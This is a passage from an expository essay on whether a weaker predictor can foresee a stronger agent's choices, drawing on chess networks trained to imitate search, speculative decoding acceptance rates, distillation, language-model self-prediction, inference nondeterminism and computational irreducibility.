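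A chess puzzle is an unusual position, though, because it has a single winning line, often a surprising one. Most positions in a game have no such line and call for a sensible move. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the fall in strength to this difference between the positions in training and those in the network's own games. The copying argument requires the predictor to be right in every position it would meet if it played. Accuracy on a special selection of positions is weak evidence of this, and extra training on the selection can make the predictions worse everywhere else.

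Predictions can also fail on boards unlike those in training. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's move, after removing from the training data positions that could only have arisen through promoting a pawn. The network matched Stockfish on 56.3% of ordinary positions, 30.5% of positions with extra pieces, such as a third white queen, and 22.7% of starting positions in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. On invented boards with up to fifteen white knights, it matched Stockfish 2.0% of the time, although 90% of its moves there were legal.

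These figures overstate the damage in some cases. A Chess960 game can begin in many reasonable ways, and 88.8% of the network's moves there were among Stockfish's ten best. But on the boards with many knights, only 13.8% were, a weakness that tests on ordinary positions alone would not have revealed.

### Winning moves that the network drops

A network can also rank the right move first partway through its calculation and then output a different one. Leela's 2024 network passes each position through 15 layers. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move it would have played if the calculation had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 *forgotten puzzles*, in which an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the network usually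 played a quiet move instead.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which Leela's network misses a win. White can checkmate in one move by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and gave 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7. The paper traces the mistake to the network giving too much weight to the defence of White's king's side.

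Sandmann and colleagues found something similar across the forgotten puzzles, where the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. To test whether this caused the errors, they altered the activity in one late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The altered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. It also failed some puzzles that the original network had solved, about one for every four it newly solved.

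A policy network's prediction is its final output, so the network did not predict the winning move in the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on these puzzles, the search gave the correct move 93.1% of its simulations on average. If these positions had come up in training, the target would have been the winning move. The network therefore mispredicted the search it was trained to predict and played worse as a result, as the copying argument would lead us to expect.

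Stopping the calculation early would not help. Using the moves from the second-to-last layer gave a playing rating of 1670, against 2268 for the full network, so the last layer must improve far more moves than it worsens. A short look ahead would help more. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network forecast a better result from the position after the correct move than from the position after the move it chose.

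### Networks that predict people

The networks that best predict human chess players do not play the best chess. The best known are the Maia networks, whose first versions, from 2020, each learned from the games of players in one rating range. On a standard test of about 884,000 positions from fast online games, these versions correctly predict 51.6% of the players' moves. Maia-2 predicts 52.0%, and Maia-3, which uses the Chessformer design and takes the players' ratings into account, predicts 57.1%, according to Monroe and colleagues.

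In 2017, Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict human Go moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's own network, which was trained by self-play. But when each network guided a search, the self-play version was the stronger player within 24 hours of starting its training from random moves.

This is consistent with the copying argument. Someone who can exactly predict the moves of a player rated 1100 can play just as that player does, including the mistakes. For a network to become as strong as Stockfish through prediction, it has to predict Stockfish's moves.

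A network that learns from many people can do somewhat better than any of them. Mészáros and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which a network that learned to predict the moves in a large collection of games outplayed every player in the collection. Different players make different mistakes, so the move most of them would choose is often better than the move any one of them chose. Such a network plays better because it doesn't predict individual players' mistakes.

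Predicting human moves can also help a program that plays differently from people. In 2016 Silver and colleagues took AlphaGo's policy network, which had been trained to predict human moves, and trained a copy further to win games. The copy beat the original more than 80% of the time, but AlphaGo played better when the original guided its search. The researchers thought this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrated on one.

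Maia-3's results give some support to Vinge's Principle. Monroe and colleagues found that making the network bigger improved its predictions several times as much for strong players as for weak ones. Weak players choose their moves for simple reasons but inconsistently, so accuracy levels off at around 50% even for a very capable predictor. Strong players are more consistent, but the reasons for their moves are harder to work out, so a more capable predictor helps more.

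### Replacing thinking time with training

The gap in playing strength between a network and its search is still large, at 2,130 Elo points for AlphaGo Zero, 693 for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela's 2024 network. Part of it could come from the training method, because a search's choices are not the ideal target for a player that can't search. A sacrifice may be correct only for a player who will find all the difficult moves that have to follow it. The network also trains on positions that the search reached, but its own mistakes, like any imitator's, lead it to different ones.

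Miłosz and colleagues tried to remove both problems. They had Leela's Chessformer network play itself without any search and learn from how its forecast of the result changed after each move. The best version gained about 17 Elo points, give or take 8. Training lasted only 2,000 steps, so a larger gain might be possible, but for now the training method seems to explain only a small part of the gap.

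The improvement was also limited to moves the network had nearly chosen already. In 71% of the puzzle positions where the original network went wrong, it had ranked the right move second. Further training on its own games corrected 29% of these, but none of the positions where the network had given the right move a probability below 5%. A search can still select a move the network rates as unlikely, because it examines the positions that follow.

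Training has nevertheless replaced much of the search. The Chessformer network reaches a rating of 2466 by looking one step ahead, which takes about 20 or 30 evaluations per move. AlphaZero reached 2470 with 400 simulations per move. The ratings come from different tournaments, so they are only roughly comparable, but the newer network seems to play about as well with far fewer evaluations.

Search can make up for weaker training too. Monroe and colleagues compared the Chessformer network with an older Leela network of about the same size. When each network played the move it rated most likely, without search, Chessformer was 278 rating points stronger. When both guided long searches, its lead was only 105 to 112 points. About half of those games were drawn, which tends to reduce rating differences, but the search probably also corrected many of the older network's errors.

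The computation that a network saves during play has to be done beforehand. AlphaGo Zero's network can choose a move in one pass because training ran 1,600 simulations for each move in millions of games, and the ChessBench network can do so because Stockfish had evaluated 15 billion moves. The 270-million-parameter ChessBench network takes about 57 milliseconds to choose a move, while the Stockfish set-up it learned from takes about 1.5 seconds. That saving makes the earlier computation worthwhile for anyone who wants to play a great many games.

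Making the network larger brings it closer to its teacher, but with diminishing returns. In the ChessBench tournament, going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 Elo points, and doubling the size from there added only 40. Adding layers while keeping the total size fixed stopped helping at about 16 layers. Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether still larger networks would close the gap or whether a different design was necessary.

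A network of this kind does the same amount of calculation in every position, however hard, while a search can continue for as long as time allows. A search also works from the rules, so in chess it can deal with a third queen or a shuffled back row without having seen one before. In Go, one of the first things people learn is the ladder, a chase of nearly forced moves that can run right across the board. AlphaGo Zero mastered it surprisingly late in its training, long after much subtler ideas. A person can follow a ladder one move at a time to see how it ends, but a network without search has to judge the outcome in a single pass.

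## A small language model guessing a large model's next words

In speculative decoding, a small language model predicts a larger model's next words while the larger model is running, whereas a chess network trained to predict a search plays without running the search. The larger language model checks every guess. Companies use this method to generate text from large models faster, and it also provides many measurements of how often a weaker system correctly predicts what a stronger one will do next.

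### How the large model checks the guesses

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It gives a probability to every token that could come next, draws one at random from those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. A large model needs a full pass through its network for each new token. But if it already has several tokens that might come next, it can work out its probabilities for all of them in one pass. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, used this to let a small model do much of the writing:

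1. The small model writes *k* tokens. For each one, the procedure records *q*, the probability the small model gave it.
2. The large model reads all *k* tokens in one pass, which gives its own probability *p* for each.
3. Going from left to right, the procedure accepts each token with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). It therefore keeps every token that the large model rates at least as highly as the small one did, and some of the others.
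4. At the first rejection, it throws away the rest of the guesses and draws a replacement from the tokens that the small model underrated, in proportion to *p* − *q*.
5. If it accepts all *k* tokens, the large model adds one more from the same pass.

Suppose the small model gives "however" 60% and "so" 40%, while the large model gives them 30% and 70%. The procedure always accepts "so" when the small model proposes it, but accepts "however" only half the time, since 0.3/0.6 is ½. The overall chance of acceptance is 0.4 + 0.6 × ½ = 70%. In the other 30% of cases, the procedure substitutes "so", the only word to which the small model gave a lower probability than the large model did. The output is therefore "however" 30% of the time and "so" 70% of the time, which matches the large model's probabilities. Leviathan and colleagues proved that the output matches the large model's probabilities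 for any two models.

The chance of acceptance is always the overlap of the two distributions, which is the smaller of *p* and *q* added up over all possible tokens. Here that is 0.3 + 0.4. The acceptance rate, α, is the average overlap over a whole text. If every guess has the same independent chance α of passing, the expected number of tokens per pass of the large model is

1 + α + α² + … + α^*k* = (1 − α^(*k*+1)) / (1 − α).

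The 1 is the token that the large model always supplies, and each power α<sup>*n*</sup> is the chance that it accepts the first *n* guesses. With α = 0.8 and *k* = 4, the formula gives about 3.4 tokens per pass instead of one, and the large model accepts all four guesses 41% of the time.

The formula can be very accurate even though real guesses aren't quite independent. In *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, Meng (2026) had a model with 1.5 billion parameters make five guesses at a time for a related model with 7 billion on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. On the first 100 problems, leaving out answers that got stuck in loops, the acceptance rate was 92.2%. At that rate, the formula predicts 4.94 tokens per pass, and Meng measured 4.97.

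### Knowing the probabilities but not the word

The acceptance rate measures how much the two models' probabilities overlap, not how often their words would match if drawn independently. In the example, the acceptance rate is 70%, but independent draws would match only 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 46% of the time. If both models gave two words 50% each, the overlap would be 100%, but independent draws would match only half the time. The procedure can accept more guesses than that because an accepted guess replaces the large model's own draw. The acceptance rate is a match rate only under greedy decoding, where both models always choose their most likely token.

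The acceptance rate therefore measures how closely the small model's probabilities match the large model's. As in rock-paper-scissors, a small model with 100% overlap in every context would do exactly as well as the large one, even though nobody could predict which word either would produce.

Part of the remaining uncertainty comes from the random numbers used to accept or reject guesses, rather than from ability. Zeng and Zanette (2026), in *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think*, point out that a computer can generate these numbers, which lie between 0 and 1, before the small model starts guessing. Suppose the small model gives a word a 50% probability. If the random number is 0.1, the word will pass as long as the large model gives it at least 5%. If the number is 0.9, the large model has to give it at least 45%. Knowing the number helps the system decide whether to guess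 further ahead or prepare alternatives.

The method uses these numbers to choose which continuations to prepare, without further training of the small model. In one test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model guessed the next words of a 70-billion-parameter one, and the average number of tokens accepted per pass rose from 4.4 to 7.3. The small model had the same kind of advantage as the observer who knew how many games Babbage's automaton had won, though it was no better at language than before.

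### What the acceptance rate depends on

The large model's size makes surprisingly little difference to how often the small model's guesses are accepted. *Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)* (Bozorgkhoo and Molybog, 2026) measured acceptance rates for many pairs of models completing descriptions of everyday situations. The table shows the pairs from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with sizes in billions of parameters.

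| Small model | Guessing the 14B model | Guessing the 32B model | Guessing the 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 67.8% | 67.0% | 66.6% |
| 1.5B | 71.1% | 71.1% | 70.8% |
| 3B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 71.4% |

Making the small model six times larger raised the acceptance rate by about five percentage points, while making the large model five times larger lowered it by about one point at most. In OPT, an older family, the largest model was the easiest to guess. The 0.5B Qwen model had an acceptance rate of 65% with the 13B OPT model and 77% with the 66B one. These figures don't fit Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence.

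Sandler, Üstün and colleagues (2025), in *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding*, give a theorem that helps to explain this. Imagine the true distribution of the next token in texts of some kind. Let *r*ₚ be how far the large model's probabilities are from it on average, and *r*_q how far the small model's are, where a distance of 0 means complete overlap and 1 means none. The distance between the two models is 1 − α. By the triangle inequality, it can't differ from *r*_q by more than *r*ₚ, so

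|α − (1 − *r*_q)| ≤ *r*ₚ.

If the small model is 0.30 from the truth and the large one 0.05, α must lie between 0.65 and 0.75. Even with a perfect large model, α would be 0.70. Once the large model is good, α mostly measures how well the small model predicts ordinary text, and it indicates very little about how much better the large model is.

Some text is easy to predict. Leviathan and colleagues replaced the small model with a table that guesses each token from the one before it. About 20% of the table's guesses for an 11-billion-parameter translation model were accepted, even though the table can't translate.

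Acceptance rates also vary with the kind of text. *SimpleTool* (2026) reports rates above 93% when the large model writes calls to software functions, which follow a strict format, compared with 70% to 85% for general text. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) found rates of 70% to 90% for pairs of Llama models. In *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026), rates were much lower when a model with about 1 billion parameters guessed for one with 7 billion, ranging from 51.8% in mathematics to 56.5% in chat.

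Meng's rate of 92%, also in mathematics, depended heavily on which two models were paired. Both had learned from the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1. When Meng replaced the small model with another 1.5B model that had not, the average number of guesses accepted out of five fell from 3.9 to 2.7.

Guessing a whole action is harder than guessing a token. In *Speculative Actions*, Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-5 play chess with its reasoning effort set to high, while the same model on low effort tried to guess each move. When it made three guesses per move, one was right 54.7% of the time. This figure is rough because the test covered only five runs of 30 steps. It also doesn't include the easy tokens that raise average accuracy on text, such as the often predictable second half of a long word.

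### Most tokens right, most answers wrong

A small model can predict most of a large model's tokens and still do far worse on the same kind of task. *R2R* (Fu, Ge et al., 2025) compared 1.5B and 32B models that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step. It took 7.6 million tokens of the 32B model's writing and checked which token the 1.5B model would have written next at each point, with both models always choosing their most likely token. Where the tokens differed, the 32B model finished the sentence from each version, and a third model judged whether the difference had changed the meaning or reasoning, or only the wording (for example, "let us" instead of "let's").

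The table shows these results next to the two models' scores on benchmarks of the same kind: AIME (an American mathematics competition for strong school students), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The match rates come from different questions from the benchmark scores, so the two are only roughly comparable.

| Task | Match rate | Tokens that change the reasoning | Benchmark | 1.5B score | 32B score |
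|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 93.2% | 2.8% | AIME | 12% | 57% |
| Programming | 89.7% | 4.7% | LiveCodeBench | 9% | 45% |
| Question answering | 79.8% | 9.7% | GPQA | 8% | 46% |

The scores are low partly because the answers are long. The 32B model wrote about 15,200 tokens per AIME question. If the small model would change the reasoning at 2.8% of them, an average answer has more than 400 such places. Many of the changes may be harmless, since a problem can have several correct solutions, but a few bad changes are enough to ruin the answer.

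A small model working alone also has to continue from its own mistakes, so its errors can lead to more errors, as with Ross and Bagnell's imitators. This didn't affect the match rate that Fu and colleagues measured, because they tested the small model on text that the large model had written. In speculative decoding, the large model replaces every rejected guess before the small model continues.

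Some of the gap in the table comes from how Fu and colleagues ran the test. The 1.5B model wrote about 28,000 tokens per question on average, close to the limit of 32,000, so it probably often reached the limit before finishing. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%, and a score of 8% suggests that the model often gave no answer. The test also always chose the most likely token, which makes these models prone to repeating themselves. DeepSeek's own tests sampled tokens at random and used only the 2024 AIME questions. In those tests, the small model scored 28.9% and the large one 72.6%, which is still a gap of about 44 points.

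Meng's experiment shows the same thing with a stronger small model. DeepSeek reports MATH-500 scores of 83.9% for the 1.5B model and 92.8% for the 7B model. The 1.5B model's guesses pass 92% of the time, but on its own it gets more than twice as many problems wrong as the 7B model.

In Meng's experiment, the large model was easiest to predict when it was stuck in a loop. With greedy decoding, the 7B model kept rechecking its own work on 46 of the 500 problems and solved none of them. The small model's guesses were accepted nearly 99% of the time in these loops. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean either that the small model has followed the large one's reasoning or that the large model is just repeating itself.

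Sandler and colleagues had a 0.5B model guess a 3B model's next words on school mathematics problems in several languages, and found that acceptance varied much less than accuracy. The gap between the best and worst languages was 13% for acceptance and 52% for correct answers. Japanese was lowest on both measures, so acceptance did carry some information about accuracy. But the small model could predict most of the large model's words even in languages where the large model usually got the answer wrong.

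### The tokens that steer the reasoning

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, studied where a model is unsure of its own next token. They had Qwen3-8B write more than a million tokens of reasoning about AIME problems and calculated the entropy at each token. Entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible next token. It is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads out.

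At about half the points, entropy was below 0.01, so the most likely token had a probability of over 99.8%. These tokens mostly finished words, code or formulas. At a fifth of the points, entropy was above 0.672, roughly that of a 60–40 choice between two tokens. The most uncertain tokens were often words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which begin a new step or change direction. Wang and colleagues call them forking tokens.

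They tested whether these tokens matter by changing how randomly the model chose them. Making the choice less random at forking tokens lowered its scores more than doing so at all the other tokens. They then trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, but let only the most uncertain 20% of tokens affect the training. An 8B model did about as well as with ordinary training, and a 32B model did better, by 7.7 percentage points on the 2024 AIME and 11.0 on the 2025 one. Training on only the other 80% gave much worse results.

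High entropy shows that a model is unsure, not that a smaller model would choose worse, but other experiments suggest that the two often go together. Fu and colleagues found that the small model's entropy averaged 3.8 times higher at tokens where its choice would have changed the reasoning than at other tokens. In Meng's experiment, over 93% of guesses at numbers and mathematical operators passed, compared with 79% at words like "wait" and "check". For the small model that had not learned from DeepSeek-R1, the rate at these words was 44%.

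Some of the disagreement at such words is due to chance. Meng varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the models choose. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the share of guesses that were the large model's most likely token from 71% to 52% at these words, but the acceptance rate stayed at about 80%. The small model still assigned "wait" roughly the same probability as the large model did, but it was harder to predict when either would write it.

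To test how much the important tokens contribute, Fu and colleagues trained a small network to recognize, from the 1.5B model's output, when its next token would change the reasoning, and to let the 32B model write that token instead. With the 32B model writing only 12.4% of the tokens, the score on AIME rose from 12% to 55%, almost the 57% that the 32B model scores alone. When they trained the network to hand over every token on which the models differed, the 32B model wrote slightly more of the text, 14.4%, but the score was only 40%, presumably because many of those tokens were harmless differences in wording. As with Keren's well-timed engine moves, the benefit depends on recognizing when the weaker side needs help.

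### Training a small model on a large one's reasoning

Speculative decoding leaves the small model unchanged. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, usually a stronger model, and this makes the student more capable. Chess networks trained on the results of a search learn in much the same way, but a language model can also learn from the teacher's written reasoning.

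In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a large reasoning model, along with smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. These include the 1.5B, 7B and 32B models in the experiments above. The 32B model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek also trained the same 32B starting model by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, and it scored 47.0%. Learning to predict a stronger model's reasoning improved the 32B model more than learning from its own successes and failures, at least for the amount of training DeepSeek gave it.

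A distilled language model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, as its teacher does, whereas a chess network has to choose its move in a single pass. The language model only has to predict one small step at a time, and it can use each step to work out the next. Larger students still do better. In Fu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek's students with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 12%, 32%, 48% and 57% on AIME.

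More training of the same kind doesn't always improve the predictions. Meng trained the 1.5B model further on about 10,000 correct solutions to other mathematics problems. In a test on 100 problems, it picked the large model's most likely token at words like "wait" 70.9% of the time, up from 64.5%. But over all 500 problems, the average number of tokens per pass went from 4.99 to 4.96, so the large model still had to run about as often to produce the same amount of text. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) argues that how often a small model's guesses are accepted predicts its usefulness in speculative decoding better than its general language ability does. Meng's result supports training directly for acceptance.

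A stronger teacher can also produce a weaker student, an effect called the capacity gap. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how well a student will predict text, based on the student's size, the amount of training data and the teacher's own loss. It measures prediction by the logarithmic loss that Foster and colleagues used. A student with unlimited size and data would match its teacher's loss, however good the teacher was. For a limited student, a better teacher helps only up to a point, after which even better teachers make the student worse.

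In the formula, the turning point depends on the ratio between the teacher's loss and the loss the student would have reached by training without a teacher. The gap is therefore a difference in the two models' abilities to learn, which parameter counts indicate only roughly. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had proposed a simpler rule, that the student's size determines the best size for its teacher.

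DeepSeek's results don't contradict this. R1 is hundreds of times larger than its smallest student, but that student may still have learned more from R1 than it would have with no teacher, even if a weaker teacher would have been better. The 2025 formula is also about predicting text in general, and the best teacher for that may not be the best for solving mathematics problems. The capacity gap still matters for Vinge's Principle, because someone who wants to improve by predicting a stronger player may learn more from one who is only somewhat stronger. A weak predictor can't reproduce the best player's choices well enough to benefit from them.

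### Models that predict themselves

If predicting an agent only required competence, a stronger model should predict a weaker one at least as well as the weaker one predicts itself. Binder and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward* with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models. They asked a model about properties of its own answers to imaginary prompts, such as whether its answer would favour a short-term or long-term option. The model had to reply without first writing out the answer, so it couldn't inspect it.

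Binder and colleagues trained each model to predict its own behaviour, then trained a second model on the first one's actual behaviour so that both had the same examples to learn from. The first model still predicted itself better, even when the second was generally more capable. It also kept predicting itself accurately after the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour. They took this as evidence that a model has some access to its own tendencies that an outside observer lacks. But they could produce this advantage only on simple tasks, not on more complex ones.

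In a later study, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) found no such advantage in 21 open models without special training. They asked the models about grammar and about which word was likely to come next, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models actually gave to the words. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. The two studies' results may disagree because they asked different kinds of question, or because only Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves.

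## Predicting Deep Blue by running a copy of it

A small language model sometimes guesses a large one's next words wrongly, but a second copy of the large model should get every word right. A copy of Deep Blue should likewise predict Deep Blue's moves, because anyone who follows the program's instructions correctly will arrive at the same move. An Arbital reader made this point by suggesting that someone could work through the program on paper.

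Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. In three minutes, roughly the average time for a move in a tournament game, it could examine 36 billion. Someone who worked through one position a minute, without sleeping, would need about 68,000 years to find a single move and 2.7 million years to play a forty-move game. Even one position a minute is optimistic, because Deep Blue evaluated each position using thousands of features. Twelve billion people could match the machine's speed in theory, but not in practice, because the results from some positions determine which ones to examine next.

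A person can run a simple enough chess program by hand. In 1952 the British mathematician Alan Turing played a game by following the instructions of a program he had helped to write, because he had no computer that could run it. Each move took about half an hour, and the program lost.

### What a copy needs

A fast computer solves the problem of time, but the copy also needs the same program as the original and the same inputs that affect its move. Those inputs often include more than the position on the board. Many engines base their search time on the clock and reuse results stored on earlier turns. In the endgame position from Haque's tests, Leela chose a winning move after 36 simulations and a drawing one after 37, so a copy that stopped one simulation early could have predicted the wrong move.

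If the agent uses random numbers, the copy needs the same ones. Computers usually generate them with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If a machine used such numbers to play rock-paper-scissors, a predictor who knew the seed could predict every throw, although the machine's opponents would see no pattern.

The copy also has to choose its move before Deep Blue does. If it runs at the same speed and gets the opponent's move at the same moment, it will give its answer just as Deep Blue plays it. The copy therefore has to run faster or prepare answers to the opponent's likely moves in advance. To predict a whole game before it begins, the predictor would also need a copy of the opponent.

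### Different answers from the same model

Even when a predictor seems to have all of this, the copy can still give a different answer. At temperature zero, a language model always chooses its most likely token and uses no random numbers, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reported a test of this. The lab gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times.

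All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". If we picked two answers at random and treated one as the agent's and the other as the copy's prediction, they would agree on the 103rd token about 98% of the time but match in full less than 8% of the time.

The differences come from rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. The errors in a language model are usually far smaller, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and a different token can change the rest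 of the text.

The answer a model gives one person can depend on how many other people are using it at that moment. A server processes several users' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up long sums. Many people had blamed the variation on the order in which a graphics processor's parallel calculations finish, but Thinking Machines Lab found that the same calculation on the same set of prompts gave exactly the same result every time.

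The researchers fixed this by making the model add its numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers then came out identical. The fix made the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another approach, from a project called LLM-42. It generates text in the usual way, then checks it and redoes parts where necessary, much as in speculative decoding. The amount of extra computation depends on how many users need reproducible answers. The paper concludes that exact reproducibility is a solvable engineering problem.

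Without such a fix, having the right seed isn't enough. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random choice of tokens but not these numerical differences. Running the copy on different hardware can also change its answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that this could happen even at temperature zero when the number or type of graphics processors changed. In models that reason at length, a rounding difference in an early token could change the reasoning that followed and whether the final answer was correct.

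As with Babbage's automaton, a copy that fails in this way lacks a fact unrelated to skill at the task, in this case how busy the server was. The copy is no less competent than the original. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace were correct, since he was born in Queens, which is part of New York City.

### The novice between two grandmasters

When the copy works, someone who barely knows the rules of chess can use it to predict all of Deep Blue's moves. Whether this refutes Vinge's Principle depends on which competence produced the prediction, the person's or the copy's.

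In an old chess trick, a novice plays two grandmasters at once by post, with White against one and Black against the other, and relays each grandmaster's moves to the other. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so the novice either draws both games or wins one and loses the other. Either way, the novice scores one point out of two, as a player of the grandmasters' strength would expect to, without choosing any moves. Someone who predicts Deep Blue by running a fast copy of it also relies on chess skill that isn't their own, although the copy gives each move in advance, while the novice learns a move only after a grandmaster has made it.

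One answer is that the predictor and the copy have the competence together, as the pupil and the neighbour did in the exam. The copying argument requires only this. But this answer makes the principle almost impossible to refute, because whenever a weak predictor succeeds, we can count whatever helped it as part of the predictor. It also makes the principle a weak limit on engineers, who could predict every move of a machine that plays far better than they do if they had a faster copy of it.

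We could instead restrict the principle, as Arbital does, to prediction "without machine aid". It is then a definite claim about people, and almost certainly true in the case of Deep Blue. But it also matters less in practice, because engineers have machines and can run a new program on thousands of test cases to see exactly what it does.

This weakens one conclusion Arbital draws from the principle, that the designer of a more capable successor has to approve it without knowing its exact actions. The conclusion still holds in many cases, but for a different reason. A copy needs the same inputs as the original, and the designer can't know in advance exactly what information the successor will receive.

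Excluding machine aid doesn't quite answer the reader either, since the reader proposed to use only pencil and paper. A third answer, which does address that proposal, is to count speed as part of competence, as in chess played with a clock.

But if speed counts, the principle is no longer only about intelligence. The same program becomes more competent on a faster computer, and a person may be unable to predict a very simple program just because it runs so many steps. The reader on Arbital also pointed out that AlphaGo had to train on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. AlphaGo is still more competent at Go than the reader, because it would win, though its need for so much training may be a good reason not to call it more intelligent than people. A player's competence also depends on the time limit, and with no limit the person with the pencil would be as good as Deep Blue.

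Counting speed as part of competence resolves the case of the person with the pencil, but not that of someone whose computer is faster than Deep Blue, since that person can meet any time limit Deep Blue can. We still need one of the other two answers for that case. The first seems better because it explains where the competence comes from, while the second only excludes the case.

### Looking for a shortcut

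A predictor wouldn't need a complete copy if there were a quicker way to find the same move, and for a wasteful program there often is. Suppose an engine looks six moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, with 30 legal moves in every position. It evaluates all 30⁶, or 729 million, positions at the end of these lines. Alpha-beta pruning abandons a line as soon as it can no longer affect the choice. If it examines moves in the best order, it evaluates only 2 × 30³ − 1 = 53,999 positions and finds the same move, unless several moves tie for best. A predictor using this method could find the engine's move up to 13,500 times faster.

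Deep Blue already used pruning of this kind. A further shortcut would make it possible to predict its exact moves with less computation, but anyone who had that shortcut could also use it to play as well as Deep Blue.

Computer scientists have proved that some calculations have no large shortcut. According to the time hierarchy theorem, some yes-or-no problems can be solved in about *g*(*n*) steps but not in *f*(*n*) steps, where *n* is the length of the input, if *g*(*n*) grows sufficiently faster than *f*(*n*) × log *f*(*n*). For example, some problems can be solved in about *n*³ steps but not in *n*². The proof constructs a program that runs each faster program on a suitable input and gives the opposite answer.

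The theorem is about how the work grows as inputs get longer without limit. An ordinary chessboard allows only a finite number of positions, so the theorem doesn't show that finding Deep Blue's move is one of these problems. In principle, a table could list Deep Blue's move in every position, and a predictor could look it up without any search. But nobody could make or store such a table, because there are more than 10⁴⁰ positions and someone would have to run Deep Blue on each one first.

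Wolfram's computational irreducibility is a stronger idea, that some systems have no shortcut for predicting them. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, studied it in elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change colour step by step. A rule determines each cell's new colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and the rule has to give black or white for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

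Some of these rules have obvious shortcuts. Under rule 128, a cell is black on the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. A stretch of black cells therefore loses one cell at each end on every step, so a stretch of 1,000 will be down to 200 after 400 steps. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, and Israeli and Goldenfeld describe it as the only elementary rule proven to be irreducible. It still has easy cases, since an all-white row stays white forever.

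Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether a complicated rule might become simpler if they ignored some of the detail. They grouped the cells into blocks and replaced each block with a single cell, which discards information. They looked for a new rule for these larger cells that would give the same result as running the original rule and grouping the cells afterwards. They found one for 240 of the 256 rules. They couldn't tell whether the other 16 were impossible to simplify or whether the search only needed more computing power.

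Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. But if we group its cells in threes, and count a group as black only when all three cells are black, the groups follow rule 128. A predictor can therefore work out how long a large solid stretch of black will last without working out the pattern around it. But nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. For rule 110, the only simple behaviour the researchers found was the trivial fact that the pattern white-black-white-black-white can be present at the start but never appears afterwards.

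Much of physics depends on leaving out detail in this way. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office with about 10²⁵ air molecules. After a few collisions, nobody can predict where any one molecule will go, but we can still forecast the temperature. Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's result as a practical demonstration of predictability. He also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argued that the laws of physics let us rule out some futures even in a world run by superhuman machines.

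The forecast that Deep Blue will win also leaves out the moves, but leaving out detail doesn't guarantee an easy prediction. Predicting whether Deep Blue will trade queens within the next ten moves requires much less detail than predicting the moves themselves, but it may take just as much calculation. For an easier prediction, the predictor has to find a question whose answer doesn't depend on the missing details.

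### Beating KataGo with its own network

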